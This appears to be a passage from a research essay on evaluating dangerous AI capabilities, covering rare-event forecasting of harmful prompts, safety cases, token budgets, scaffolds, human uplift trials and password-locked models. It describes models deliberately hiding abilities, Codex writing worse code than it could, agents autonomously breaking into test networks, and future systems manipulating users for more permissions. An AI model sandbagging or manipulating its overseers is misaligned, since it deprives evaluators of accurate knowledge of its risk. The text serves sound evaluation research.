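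Most of the risk tends to come from a few prompts with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain worse ones. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues turn each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score ψ should be roughly a straight line:

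log P(score > ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should have a probability of about 1.7%. A test that sampled one output from each of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing.

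In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. On average, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method did better with larger samples. In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, it was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. It underestimated the true value, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

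These experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific text, although a model can give the same instructions in many wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, and were right 75% of the time about when the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

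The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output from *n* prompts:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This is pass@k, except that each attempt can have a different probability of success. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%.

Extrapolating beyond the test requires an assumption about the shape of the tail. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no harmful output, the rule of three bounds the average rate at 0.3% whatever the distribution, but it can't be used to estimate how bad the worst prompt among a million will be. Jones and colleagues can estimate that if the straight line continues and future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Their experiments did not cover attackers who change their prompts in response to what the model does, as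 real attackers do. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which prompts were in the test.

Cost is a further obstacle for agents. Whether a run succeeds depends on what the environment sends back, so evaluators can't calculate the chance of success from token probabilities alone and would have to repeat the run. Running each of 100 prompts 100 times on "The Last Ones" would cost about $850,000.

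Later work has tried to make the estimates more efficient or more general. Jones and colleagues had suggested importance sampling to save computing, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports that other researchers have since used it to estimate, more efficiently than by direct sampling, the probability that a single prompt produces harmful output. The paper itself has the more modest aim of ranking prompts that have not yet produced a failure, so that evaluators know which ones to sample further. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt methods from statistical physics that deliberately push sampling towards unusual outputs, and describe the field as "still in its infancy". *SCARCE* aims to calculate how often a model will break its safety rules when a stated fraction of its users are hostile, and objects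 that forecasts based on the number of prompts do not estimate this.

### From a failed test to "not capable"

Even a very low success rate on a test is not enough to show that an agent can't do the hazardous task itself. To conclude that, developers need a further argument, which they can set out in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

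The simplest safety case for an AI system is that it is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards. This is called an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one as a set of capability "red lines" and evidence that the system crosses none of them. The reasoning is that any agent that could do the hazardous task could also do a proxy task. This agent can't do the proxy task, so it can't do the hazardous one either.

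The inference works only if the proxy is easier than the real task and the real task requires the skills that the proxy tests. If every route to the real goal goes through the proxy, 299 failures at the proxy put the success rate for both tasks below 1%. That bound doesn't apply to the real task if some routes avoid the proxy, the same problem that made the milestone estimates too low. An inference from Mythos Preview's April failure in the office-computing part of "Cooling Tower" has this weakness, because an attacker with another way into the industrial systems might not need to complete that part.

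*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to cyber attacks. It tells developers to begin with the easiest risk models, the ways of causing harm that demand the least skill from the AI system. If the system can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. In one example, the system lets a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, and the developer has to show that the system does not bring the non-expert up to the apprentice's level.

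Each step in the template has its own assumption, called a side-claim, such as that the challenges are representative of real attacks. Developers also list "defeaters", reasons the evidence might not support a claim. Goemans and colleagues separate known kinds of attack, which developers can test for, from new kinds, which developers can only watch for after release. They don't put a number on acceptable risk because they think a figure would suggest more precision than current evaluations can support. A bound such as "below 1%" can therefore be evidence in the case without being its conclusion.

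Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, add conditions about what happens outside the test. The system must fail the proxy tasks even after developers have trained it to do them, using training that is good at bringing out whatever ability is there. It must also stay incapable throughout its use, even if it learns from experience or somebody modifies it. The red team, the people who play the attackers, must be about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team will always miss something, particularly improvements in scaffolding.

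They address this with a margin of safety. Evaluators test easier versions of the task as well as the full one, and the margin is the difference in difficulty between the hardest version the system can do and the hazardous task. Results from "The Last Ones" show why this helps. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the range but completed half of the steps on average. A model that always stopped at the second step would have the same success rate, zero, but a much wider margin. A slightly better scaffold might get Opus 4.6 to the end, but probably not the other model.

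Inability arguments become less useful as systems improve. Clymer and colleagues say these arguments can be strong but expect them not to work for very capable systems. The later results from AISI's ranges support this. GPT-6.2 Astra successfully attacked the Zero Energy network in all 12 runs, so its developer can't argue that it is unable to attack a network like that and has to rely instead on safeguards or on how the model behaves.

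### Is a capability an upper bound or a lower bound?

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability as a number, produced by a capability evaluation, that sets an upper bound on how high particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure could be the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.

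On this definition, whether an agent has a capability depends on both the model and its deployment. If an agent has failed 299 times in a row and its users will make 50 similar attempts, the upper bound on the expected number of successful attacks is 0.5. With 100,000 attempts, the bound is 1,000, which is too high to be reassuring. The agent is equally skilled in both cases, so we would ordinarily say that only the danger had grown, but under this definition its capability has changed too. The definition suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the amount of harm is what matters for that decision.

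The definition also makes any sufficiently large number a correct capability, even one too high to be useful. Evaluators need the lowest upper bound they can justify.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that repeated failures can justify an upper bound on a system's capability, because they think evaluations establish only lower bounds. A success proves that the system can do at least that much, but evaluators have no principled way to tell whether a failure is due to the system's limits or their own. The paper's main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of one common type. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% of them in one attempt each, and all of them in several. No statistical bound from the first test would have accounted for this, because such bounds assume fixed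 test conditions, and the new scaffold changed them.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put the lower-bound view into a formula. They place a system's true level of danger, *y*ₜ, on a single scale and assume that it fails every test above that level. The evaluators report the highest level at which it passes a test. The chance that they report a level no higher than *y* is

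F(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ

where *r* measures how sensitive the tests are at each level. The reported level can never be too high, and it is too low whenever the tests near the top miss something. Suppose that *r* is 2 throughout and the system is one full level above a danger threshold. The evaluators will still miss the crossing with probability e⁻², or about 14%. If the system is only a tenth of a level above the threshold, they will miss it about 82% of the time. In this model, then, tests are least reliable just after a system becomes dangerous.

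Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse. Attackers can use only the abilities they manage to draw out of a system, so a competent evaluation could in principle set an upper bound on what they will achieve. The evaluators would have to be better than the attackers at drawing out these abilities, perhaps because they have a version without safeguards or can train the model further. They would also have to keep the model's parameters secure, since an attacker who stole them would have the same advantages. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall short of this standard and that it may be out of reach against well-funded states. They see no comparable exception for a system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no person had discovered.

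This makes the disagreement with Redwood's definition narrower than it looks. The definition requires a bound in a stated deployment, with particular models, while Barnett and Thiergart mainly deny that testing can bound a system's full potential. Their argument is also weaker for systems that are very far from dangerous. Clymer and colleagues cite GPT-2, a 2019 model, as unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to believe that a better scaffold would change that.

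### What a finite test can certify

*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows mathematically that what we can conclude from repeated failures depends on the kind of claim. The paper defines a capability over a whole family of tasks, with a rule for combining the results. The rule could take the average over the family or the worst result in it.

Evaluators can certify an agent's average success rate from a random sample of runs, regardless of the model's internals. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes at most about 385 runs. If the agent will work in several unrelated environments, the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of environments. If the environments overlap, evaluators can reuse runs from one environment for another by weighting them, as in importance sampling, and need far fewer.

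Claims about every task in the family are different. Wu and colleagues consider a model that gives a yes-or-no answer to every possible input of *n* bits, and ask how many inputs produce the wrong answer. They prove that no method of testing the model from outside can reliably estimate this number within *M* if the number of tests, *T*, satisfies

*T* × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻²

The proof compares a model that makes no mistakes with one that makes 2*M* + 1 mistakes in a randomly placed block of neighbouring inputs. With so few tests, the evaluator has at most a 25% chance of hitting the block, and otherwise the two models look identical. There are about a billion 30-bit inputs, and a million tests would not reliably distinguish a perfect model from one with 267 mistakes.

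For a hazardous capability, we can read the "mistakes" as inputs that get a model to do harm. A user who typed inputs at random would find one of the 267 about once in four million tries, and a million tests are enough to show that this average risk is small. But an attacker who knew where the block was would succeed every time. In the same way, 299 failures can support the claim that an agent succeeds in fewer than 1% of runs like these, which is about an average. They don't support the claim that the agent can't do the task if that means with any prompt, scaffold or amount of help, because that claim is about the worst case.

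Wu and colleagues prove the result for Boolean circuits, a simple mathematical model of computation, and only expect something similar for neural networks. The result is about testing from outside, so it does not rule out learning more by examining a model's internal workings. It also does not hold for every restricted class of models. One exception is parity functions, which check whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. A wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the error only about one time in a million.

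Repeated failures are evidence about untested inputs only if there is some known connection between those inputs and the ones evaluators tested. A margin of safety, for example, assumes that an agent that fails at easy tasks will also fail at hard ones. That assumption is usually sensible, but it needs evidence, because the tasks that are hard for language models are not always the ones that are hard for people, as results on METR's 2-to-30-minute tasks showed.

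## With which tools, computing budget and human help is the agent capable?

A claim that "the agent can break into the network" may be about the model's weights, a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it. It may instead be about those weights in a particular scaffold, with particular tools and a token limit, or about a person who uses the model and supplies some of the skill. AISI's results on "The Last Ones" are about weights in a scaffold, and could have been quite different with other tools or a smaller budget.

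### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, proposed terms for distinguishing these conditions. Their paper, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, defines affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" available to a system, such as internet access.

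A system's contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from its present situation. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, even ones it has no way to get. Each category therefore includes the one before it.

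A chatbot saved in cold storage, for example, has the absolute capability to chat, but not the contextual or reachable capability, because somebody has to load it first. GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator, so the addition is a reachable capability.

Suppose we ask an agent to list the machines on a test network. It knows how to use a network scanner, an ordinary program for this job, but its computer has one installed only in the case shown in the last row of the table.

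| The agent's situation | Contextually capable? | Reachably capable? | Absolutely capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights saved on a disk, not running | No | No | Yes |
| Running in a sealed sandbox, with no way to download or write programs | No | No | Yes |
| Running with internet access and able to install software | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running with the scanner installed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent has the same weights in all four rows. An evaluator who tests it in the sealed sandbox and reports that it "can't map a network" is right about the sandbox, but the same agent may soon map one for a customer who gives it an internet connection.

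Contextual and reachable are hard to tell apart for agents that can program, because "right now" has no fixed length. If an agent spends ten minutes writing its own scanner, we could say that it was capable all along or that it became capable after ten minutes. A missing tool is a weak barrier for such agents. Help Net Security reports that the models on the Zero Energy range built or repaired their own tools.

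Later work from Apollo Research by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) separates affordances from permissions, which it defines as the authorisations a system has to exercise its capabilities through its affordances. For example, an agent may have an internet connection but no authorisation to download anything. If only a written instruction forbids downloading a scanner, the agent can still reach it, whereas a firewall that blocks the download may put it out of reach. Stix and colleagues also advise planning for future systems that manipulate users into giving them more affordances or permissions. With such a system, an administrator who is easy to persuade would add to what the agent can reach.

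The definitions depend on what counts as part of the system. Sharkey and colleagues include prompts, scaffolding and attached databases. They note that a model with no skill at cyber attacks may be part of a system that has some, if the system's standing instructions include the documentation for attack software. On their definitions, an operator who pastes in that documentation creates a new system with greater absolute capabilities. If an agent instead finds the documentation online and reads it, the system is the same one using an affordance, even though the model receives the same text. Sharkey and colleagues also list scaffolding among the things that determine a system's affordances, so a new scaffold could count as a change to the system or to its situation. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by listing what they held fixed.

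Absolute capability is the hardest of the three to rule out, because no test can cover every hypothetical set of tools. Sharkey and colleagues hold that extra affordances don't change it but that training can increase it. The effect of training raises a separate question of whether to count abilities that appear only after someone changes the weights.

### Changing only the scaffold

METR normally measures time horizons with its own fairly simple scaffolds, and some people suspected that this made models look weaker than they are. Developers have put far more work into their commercial coding scaffolds. In February, METR (2026) compared the two kinds by running Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 in METR's Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice before each action, several more propose actions, others rate the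 proposals, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

Neither commercial scaffold had a clear effect. METR bootstrapped its results, recalculating the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The budgets were 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. Because Claude Code might use more tokens than ReAct, METR also tried it with 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.

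The scaffolds that helped DeepSeek-V4 with household tasks and GPT-4 Turbo with software flaws had much larger effects. But METR was comparing general scaffolds that already worked well, so there may have been little left to gain. Claude Code and Codex are also mainly for interactive use, in which a person often checks the work. In METR's tests, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. These results are fairly good evidence that METR's choice of scaffold has not made it greatly underestimate these two models' ability at software tasks, but weaker evidence about what somebody could achieve with a scaffold built for one attack.

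The best scaffold may also differ between models. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. If that holds up, a comparison that puts both models in the same scaffold will favour one of them.

Adding tools can matter more than swapping one good scaffold for another. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge scientific ideas, compared the same models with and without tools. Accuracy on one family of tasks rose from near zero without tools to roughly two-thirds with tools and a limit of 50 messages. The models worked from a fixed collection of evidence dated only before a cut-off, so they could not have looked up the answers.

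### Changing only the token budget

Evaluators used to lose little by keeping budgets small, because models got stuck early and extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this stopped being true for leading models on cyber tasks around November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and its partner Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run cost about $10 on average and at most $60.

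AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If one doubling adds 3 points, adding 15 points takes five doublings, or 32 times as many tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, and it could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold.

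Later tests cover more fields. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives results for time horizons, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares typical budgets in published evaluations with much larger ones. In the table, "points" are percentage points, averaged over six models.

| Test | Smaller budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million | 50 million | 80% horizon rises from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
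| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | Up 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | Up 11.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | Up 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | Up 0.3 points |

If a regulator required safeguards once a model's 80% horizon reached one hour, the model in the first row would need them when tested at the larger budget but not at the smaller one. The budget also affects how fast AI appears to be improving. For leading models of the past year, AISI's trend in cyber horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

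More tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Telling an agent only whether its answer is right can help too. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that could resubmit answers gained 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. The agents in AISI's cyber tests also learned whether they had succeeded, as a real attacker usually would.

Long tasks also need more tokens. Across cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed grew roughly in proportion to human completion time to the power of 0.7 to 1. A task that takes people ten times as long would therefore need about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most for a hazardous capability. No model AISI tested finished "The Last Ones", which takes an estimated 20 hours of human work, with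 fewer than 30 million tokens.

The relationship is loose, though. AISI reports that Mythos Preview, with only 2.5 million tokens, succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's narrow cyber tasks that take experts more than eight hours.

### How two agents can swap places

We can plot the agent's success rate against its token budget, with each step along the horizontal axis multiplying the budget by ten. For a hard task, the curve usually starts flat, near zero, because the agent runs out of tokens before it can finish. It then climbs, and may level off once extra tokens stop helping.

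Evaluators can plot success rate against token budget from one set of long runs. For each smaller budget, they count a run as a failure if it had not succeeded within that budget. This saves money but assumes that an agent works the same way whatever its budget. METR's scaffolds show the agent how many tokens it has left, so an agent with 2.5 million tokens might hurry and explore less than one with 50 million.

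Suppose agent A succeeds in 30% of runs with 1 million tokens and gains 5 percentage points with every tenfold increase in tokens. Agent B succeeds in only 10% of runs with 1 million tokens but gains 20 points with every tenfold increase.

| Token budget | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 10% |
| 10 million | 35% | 30% |
| About 22 million | 37% | 37% |
| 100 million | 40% | 50% |

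The curves cross where 30 + 5*x* = 10 + 20*x*, with *x* the number of tenfold increases in the token budget. The solution is *x* = 1.33, or about 22 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at 10 million tokens will rank A as more capable, and one who continues to 100 million will rank B higher. Both are correct for the budget they used, so the ranking is meaningful only when the budget is stated.

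Models differ in how much they gain from a larger budget. *Proof of Time* found that when the limit rose from 15 to 50 messages, Claude models gained the most, while Gemini models started strongly and gained moderately. A larger budget can also erase a difference between models. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest cyber tasks on every attempt, while Mythos Preview did so on all six. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth on every attempt too.

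The best way to spend one model's tokens can also depend on how large the budget is. Evaluators can put all the tokens into one long run or divide them among ten short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath. Three of the newer models still did better on FrontierMath with one long run at the 10-million limit. Short runs help little if none is long enough to reach an answer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents gain less from parallel runs in practice than pass@k implies, because they often fail to pick out the correct attempt.

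### Choosing the budget by the threat or by the curve

Some evaluators base the computing budget on what an attacker could spend. In METR's 2024 example protocol for AI systems that cause harm autonomously, the budget is at least twice the cost of the human labour a task requires. If a skilled attacker's time costs $100 an hour, the 20 hours of work in "The Last Ones" would cost $2,000, and the budget under METR's rule would be at least $4,000. That is about 47 times AISI's budget of 100 million tokens, which costs about $85 at Opus prices.

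METR accepts the objection that an agent that costs 20 times as much as a person could still be dangerous. It replies that such an agent could not compete economically with people, which some threat models require it to do, and that agents at the time generally made poor use of much larger budgets. AISI's later results have weakened the second reason for cyber tasks. METR's factor of two was for routine work that an agent would have to do reliably. For a catastrophic act that needs to succeed only once, METR suggests something like ten times the budget, with the agent free to choose between one long attempt and many short ones.

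A budget based on the threat fits the decision that a developer has to make. Testing with a high budget shows what a rich and determined group could achieve, and testing with a low one shows what almost anybody could afford. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every completed run of Zero Energy, but Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with $200 and one night could hope to succeed only with GPT-6.2 Astra. That model needed a median of 73.1 million tokens, so if it had worked the same way with that number as its limit, it would have succeeded in about half of its runs.

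Nobody knows attackers' budgets very well, and token prices fall. An attack that is too expensive for most criminals this year may be cheap next year, even with the same model. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights has to consider prices over many years.

AISI prefers to raise the budget until the results stop improving. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which a model no longer solves harder tasks when it gets more tokens. With this approach, evaluators don't have to guess about attackers, and they can tell whether a model lacks the ability or ran out of tokens. But it is expensive, and if the score rises by the same number of points each time the budget doubles, there is no natural place to stop.

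A flat stretch in the curve can also mislead an evaluator. On "The Last Ones", a graph of complete attacks would have stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 20 million because nothing was changing would have missed every success. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* treats a curve of completed steps as level when it gains less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Two of the paper's five models had levelled off by 100 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low level and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview at a high one, while the other three were still improving. The paper notes that a different scaffold might start a level curve rising again.

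More computing can even make an agent perform worse. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found a plateau beyond which agents often became unstable and their performance declined. AISI's curves could not show such a decline, because AISI counted a run as successful from its first correct answer onwards, even if the agent later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. For a hazardous task, counting the first success is often right, because an attacker who already has the stolen files keeps them even if the agent then makes mistakes.

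Irregular has proposed a measure between the two approaches, the cost per success. Suppose runs that cost $10 succeed 5% of the time, so that each success costs $200 on average. If $40 runs succeed 40% of the time and $100 runs succeed half the time, a success costs $100 with the $40 runs and $200 with the $100 runs. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget at which this cost is lowest. That budget is a good estimate of what an attacker with many possible targets would spend on each run, but an attacker who wants a particular company's data might pay more for a higher success rate.

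AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens for tracking progress over time, even though it knows the cap understates what models can do. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A low, fixed cap is useful for comparing models over the years, but failure under it is poor evidence that a model can't do a task. To judge that, evaluators need to measure success rates across a range of token budgets, up to a high one, and check the rate at whatever budget an attacker could plausibly afford.

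### When a person uses the model

A human uplift trial measures how much a model adds to what people can already do. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the novices finished with language models and 6.6% with only the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose dividing the first kind of figure by the second:

U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

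Here U is about 0.79, which at face value means the models made people slightly less likely to finish. But so few people finished that a rough 95% interval for U runs from 0.2 to 2.8. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a safety trial might need to detect. The trial is evidence against an effect that large for novices with mid-2025 models, but not against a doubling.

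The ratio can be misleading when few people succeed. If nobody in the internet-only group had finished and one person in the other group had, U would have been infinite, even though the success rates would have differed by only 1.3 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a sign that a system needs the highest level of scrutiny.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing the AI system alone as well, but the laboratory trial has no such comparison. A language model alone would have scored zero, but only because it lacked an affordance, the means to do physical work. The novices' failures also don't show that the models lacked the necessary knowledge, since a novice may not know what to ask, may misunderstand a correct answer, or may spoil a sample while following good instructions. An agent that could hire a trained technician would avoid some of these problems, and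 METR's protocol explicitly covers systems that obtain human help by hiring or manipulating people. The laboratory work might then be what Sharkey and colleagues call reachable, and its success would depend partly on the technician's skill.

A cyber attack requires no physical work, so the agent's own score is a much better guide to what a person could do with it than it would be for a physical task. GPT-6.2 Astra attacked Zero Energy without human help. A novice who could start the same agent, with its safeguards off, on a similar network would have about the same chance of success while contributing almost nothing. Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and that a person steering the agent might improve its results. An expert could still make the attack faster or cheaper on a network that the agent already breaks into every time,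 and might help it break into one where it fails alone.

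## Does an ability count if it appears only after further training?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a relatively small set of examples. Unlike extra tools, tokens or human help, it changes the model's weights. It can turn a model that fails at a task into one that succeeds, and people then disagree about whether the model was capable all along. Researchers call the capability latent if the model already had it and the training only brought it out, or elicited it, rather than teaching it to the model.

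### Two definitions and a French dictionary

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, defines a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent. Researchers can show this by getting the model to do the task through prompting, editing its internals, or fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training (pre-training) used. They can also show it indirectly, by finding that the model can do another task that requires the first.

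The researchers wanted this definition because Codex sometimes wrote worse code than it could. It wrote worse code when the examples in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when they had none, and the gap was wider for larger models. Since Codex had shown that it could write the better code, the researchers attributed the worse code to misalignment rather than a lack of skill.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively supply the capability. A capability the model possesses is hidden from a developer or auditor who doesn't know such a prompt.

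Their example is translating single words from French to English. It is reasonable to prompt the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to include a French-English dictionary in the prompt, because the model could then look up every answer. The table extends the example to training.

| When the model translates correctly | Does it possess the capability? | Is it capable on the Codex definition? |
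|---|---|---|
| When it is told to imitate a translator | Yes | Yes |
| Only with a dictionary in the prompt | No | Not on this evidence |
| Only after fine-tuning on ten word pairs | No | Yes |
| Only after fine-tuning on a whole dictionary | No | Unclear |

The last row is a problem for the Codex definition. A dictionary of 20,000 words might come to 200,000 tokens, which is one five-millionth of the data for a model pre-trained on a trillion tokens. By quantity alone, fine-tuning on the dictionary would count as elicitation even if the model had never seen a word of French. The Codex researchers do rule out techniques that add new capabilities, but to apply that rule, we would already have to know whether the model had the ability, which is what we want to find out.

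The definition from Greenblatt and colleagues gives an odd result in the third row. Ten word pairs are too few to teach a model French, so the model must have known most of the words already, yet under this definition it does not "possess" the capability if no prompt brings it out. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this and say their definition covers abilities that someone could exploit by misusing a model through a developer's interface, or that a misaligned model could exploit on its own. It leaves out abilities that people with access to the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning.

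### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hid models' abilities so that they could test elicitation methods knowing there was something to find. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed at both ends of the prompt. To keep the models from treating any odd sentence as the password, the researchers also trained them to answer badly when they saw a wrong one.

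The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. They knew how much there was to recover because they could measure how well each model did with the password.

| Task | Problems | Model with the hidden ability | Weak model it imitated | Result of fine-tuning on good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek 7B (coding version) | Pythia 1B | Close to full recovery |
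| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek 7B (maths version) | Pythia 1B | Close to full recovery |
| Explaining mistakes in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek 7B (coding version) | Pythia 1B | Large gap remained |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | Close to full recovery, but slower |

On tasks with long answers, training many times on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a whole worked answer carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

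The shortfall in explaining mistakes probably came from the demonstrations. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to raise the hidden ability above the level of the reference answers, so training on those answers could not fully restore it. When they fine-tuned on samples from the stronger model instead, they recovered nearly all of the ability.

Poor demonstrations were a more general problem. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's level but often left them far below their own full ability, however many answers the researchers used. In 2024, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues think their result weakens the conclusions that such tests support. If a model is better at a hazardous task than anyone who could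 demonstrate it, fine-tuning it on demonstrations may not reveal how good it is.

### When evaluators can only mark the answers

Evaluators who have no good demonstrations may still be able to recognise a good answer. They can then use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. In the simplest version that Greenblatt and colleagues tried, the model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round.

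Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining mistakes. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which is very bad at mathematics, and so produced few correct solutions to learn from. It generally failed when the model was locked to produce random tokens. Starting with a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, because the model then got enough answers right to learn from the rewards.

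The success on code may overstate how well further training can bring out real hidden abilities. The researchers had trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones, so even a locked model made a recognisable attempt at each task. A real model with a hidden ability might never produce a good answer for rewards to reinforce.

A password is also a simple lock, so fine-tuning might remove it more easily than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. To check this, the researchers trained small models from scratch with the password in place, on a toy task of applying simple functions to digits. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards, but still few. None of the experiments involved agents working through long tasks, and the largest locked models had only 7 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

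In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a tougher lock using circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing. Prompting could still recover hidden performance on multiple-choice questions from models with either kind of lock, but on the coding task only fine-tuning got past the tougher one. An evaluator who had tried only prompts on that task would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do it. The researchers recommend fine-tuning when evaluators have the necessary access.

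### Where does eliciting end and teaching begin?

Researchers know that a password-locked model has the ability because they built it to, but with an ordinary model they have to infer from the further training whether the ability was already there.

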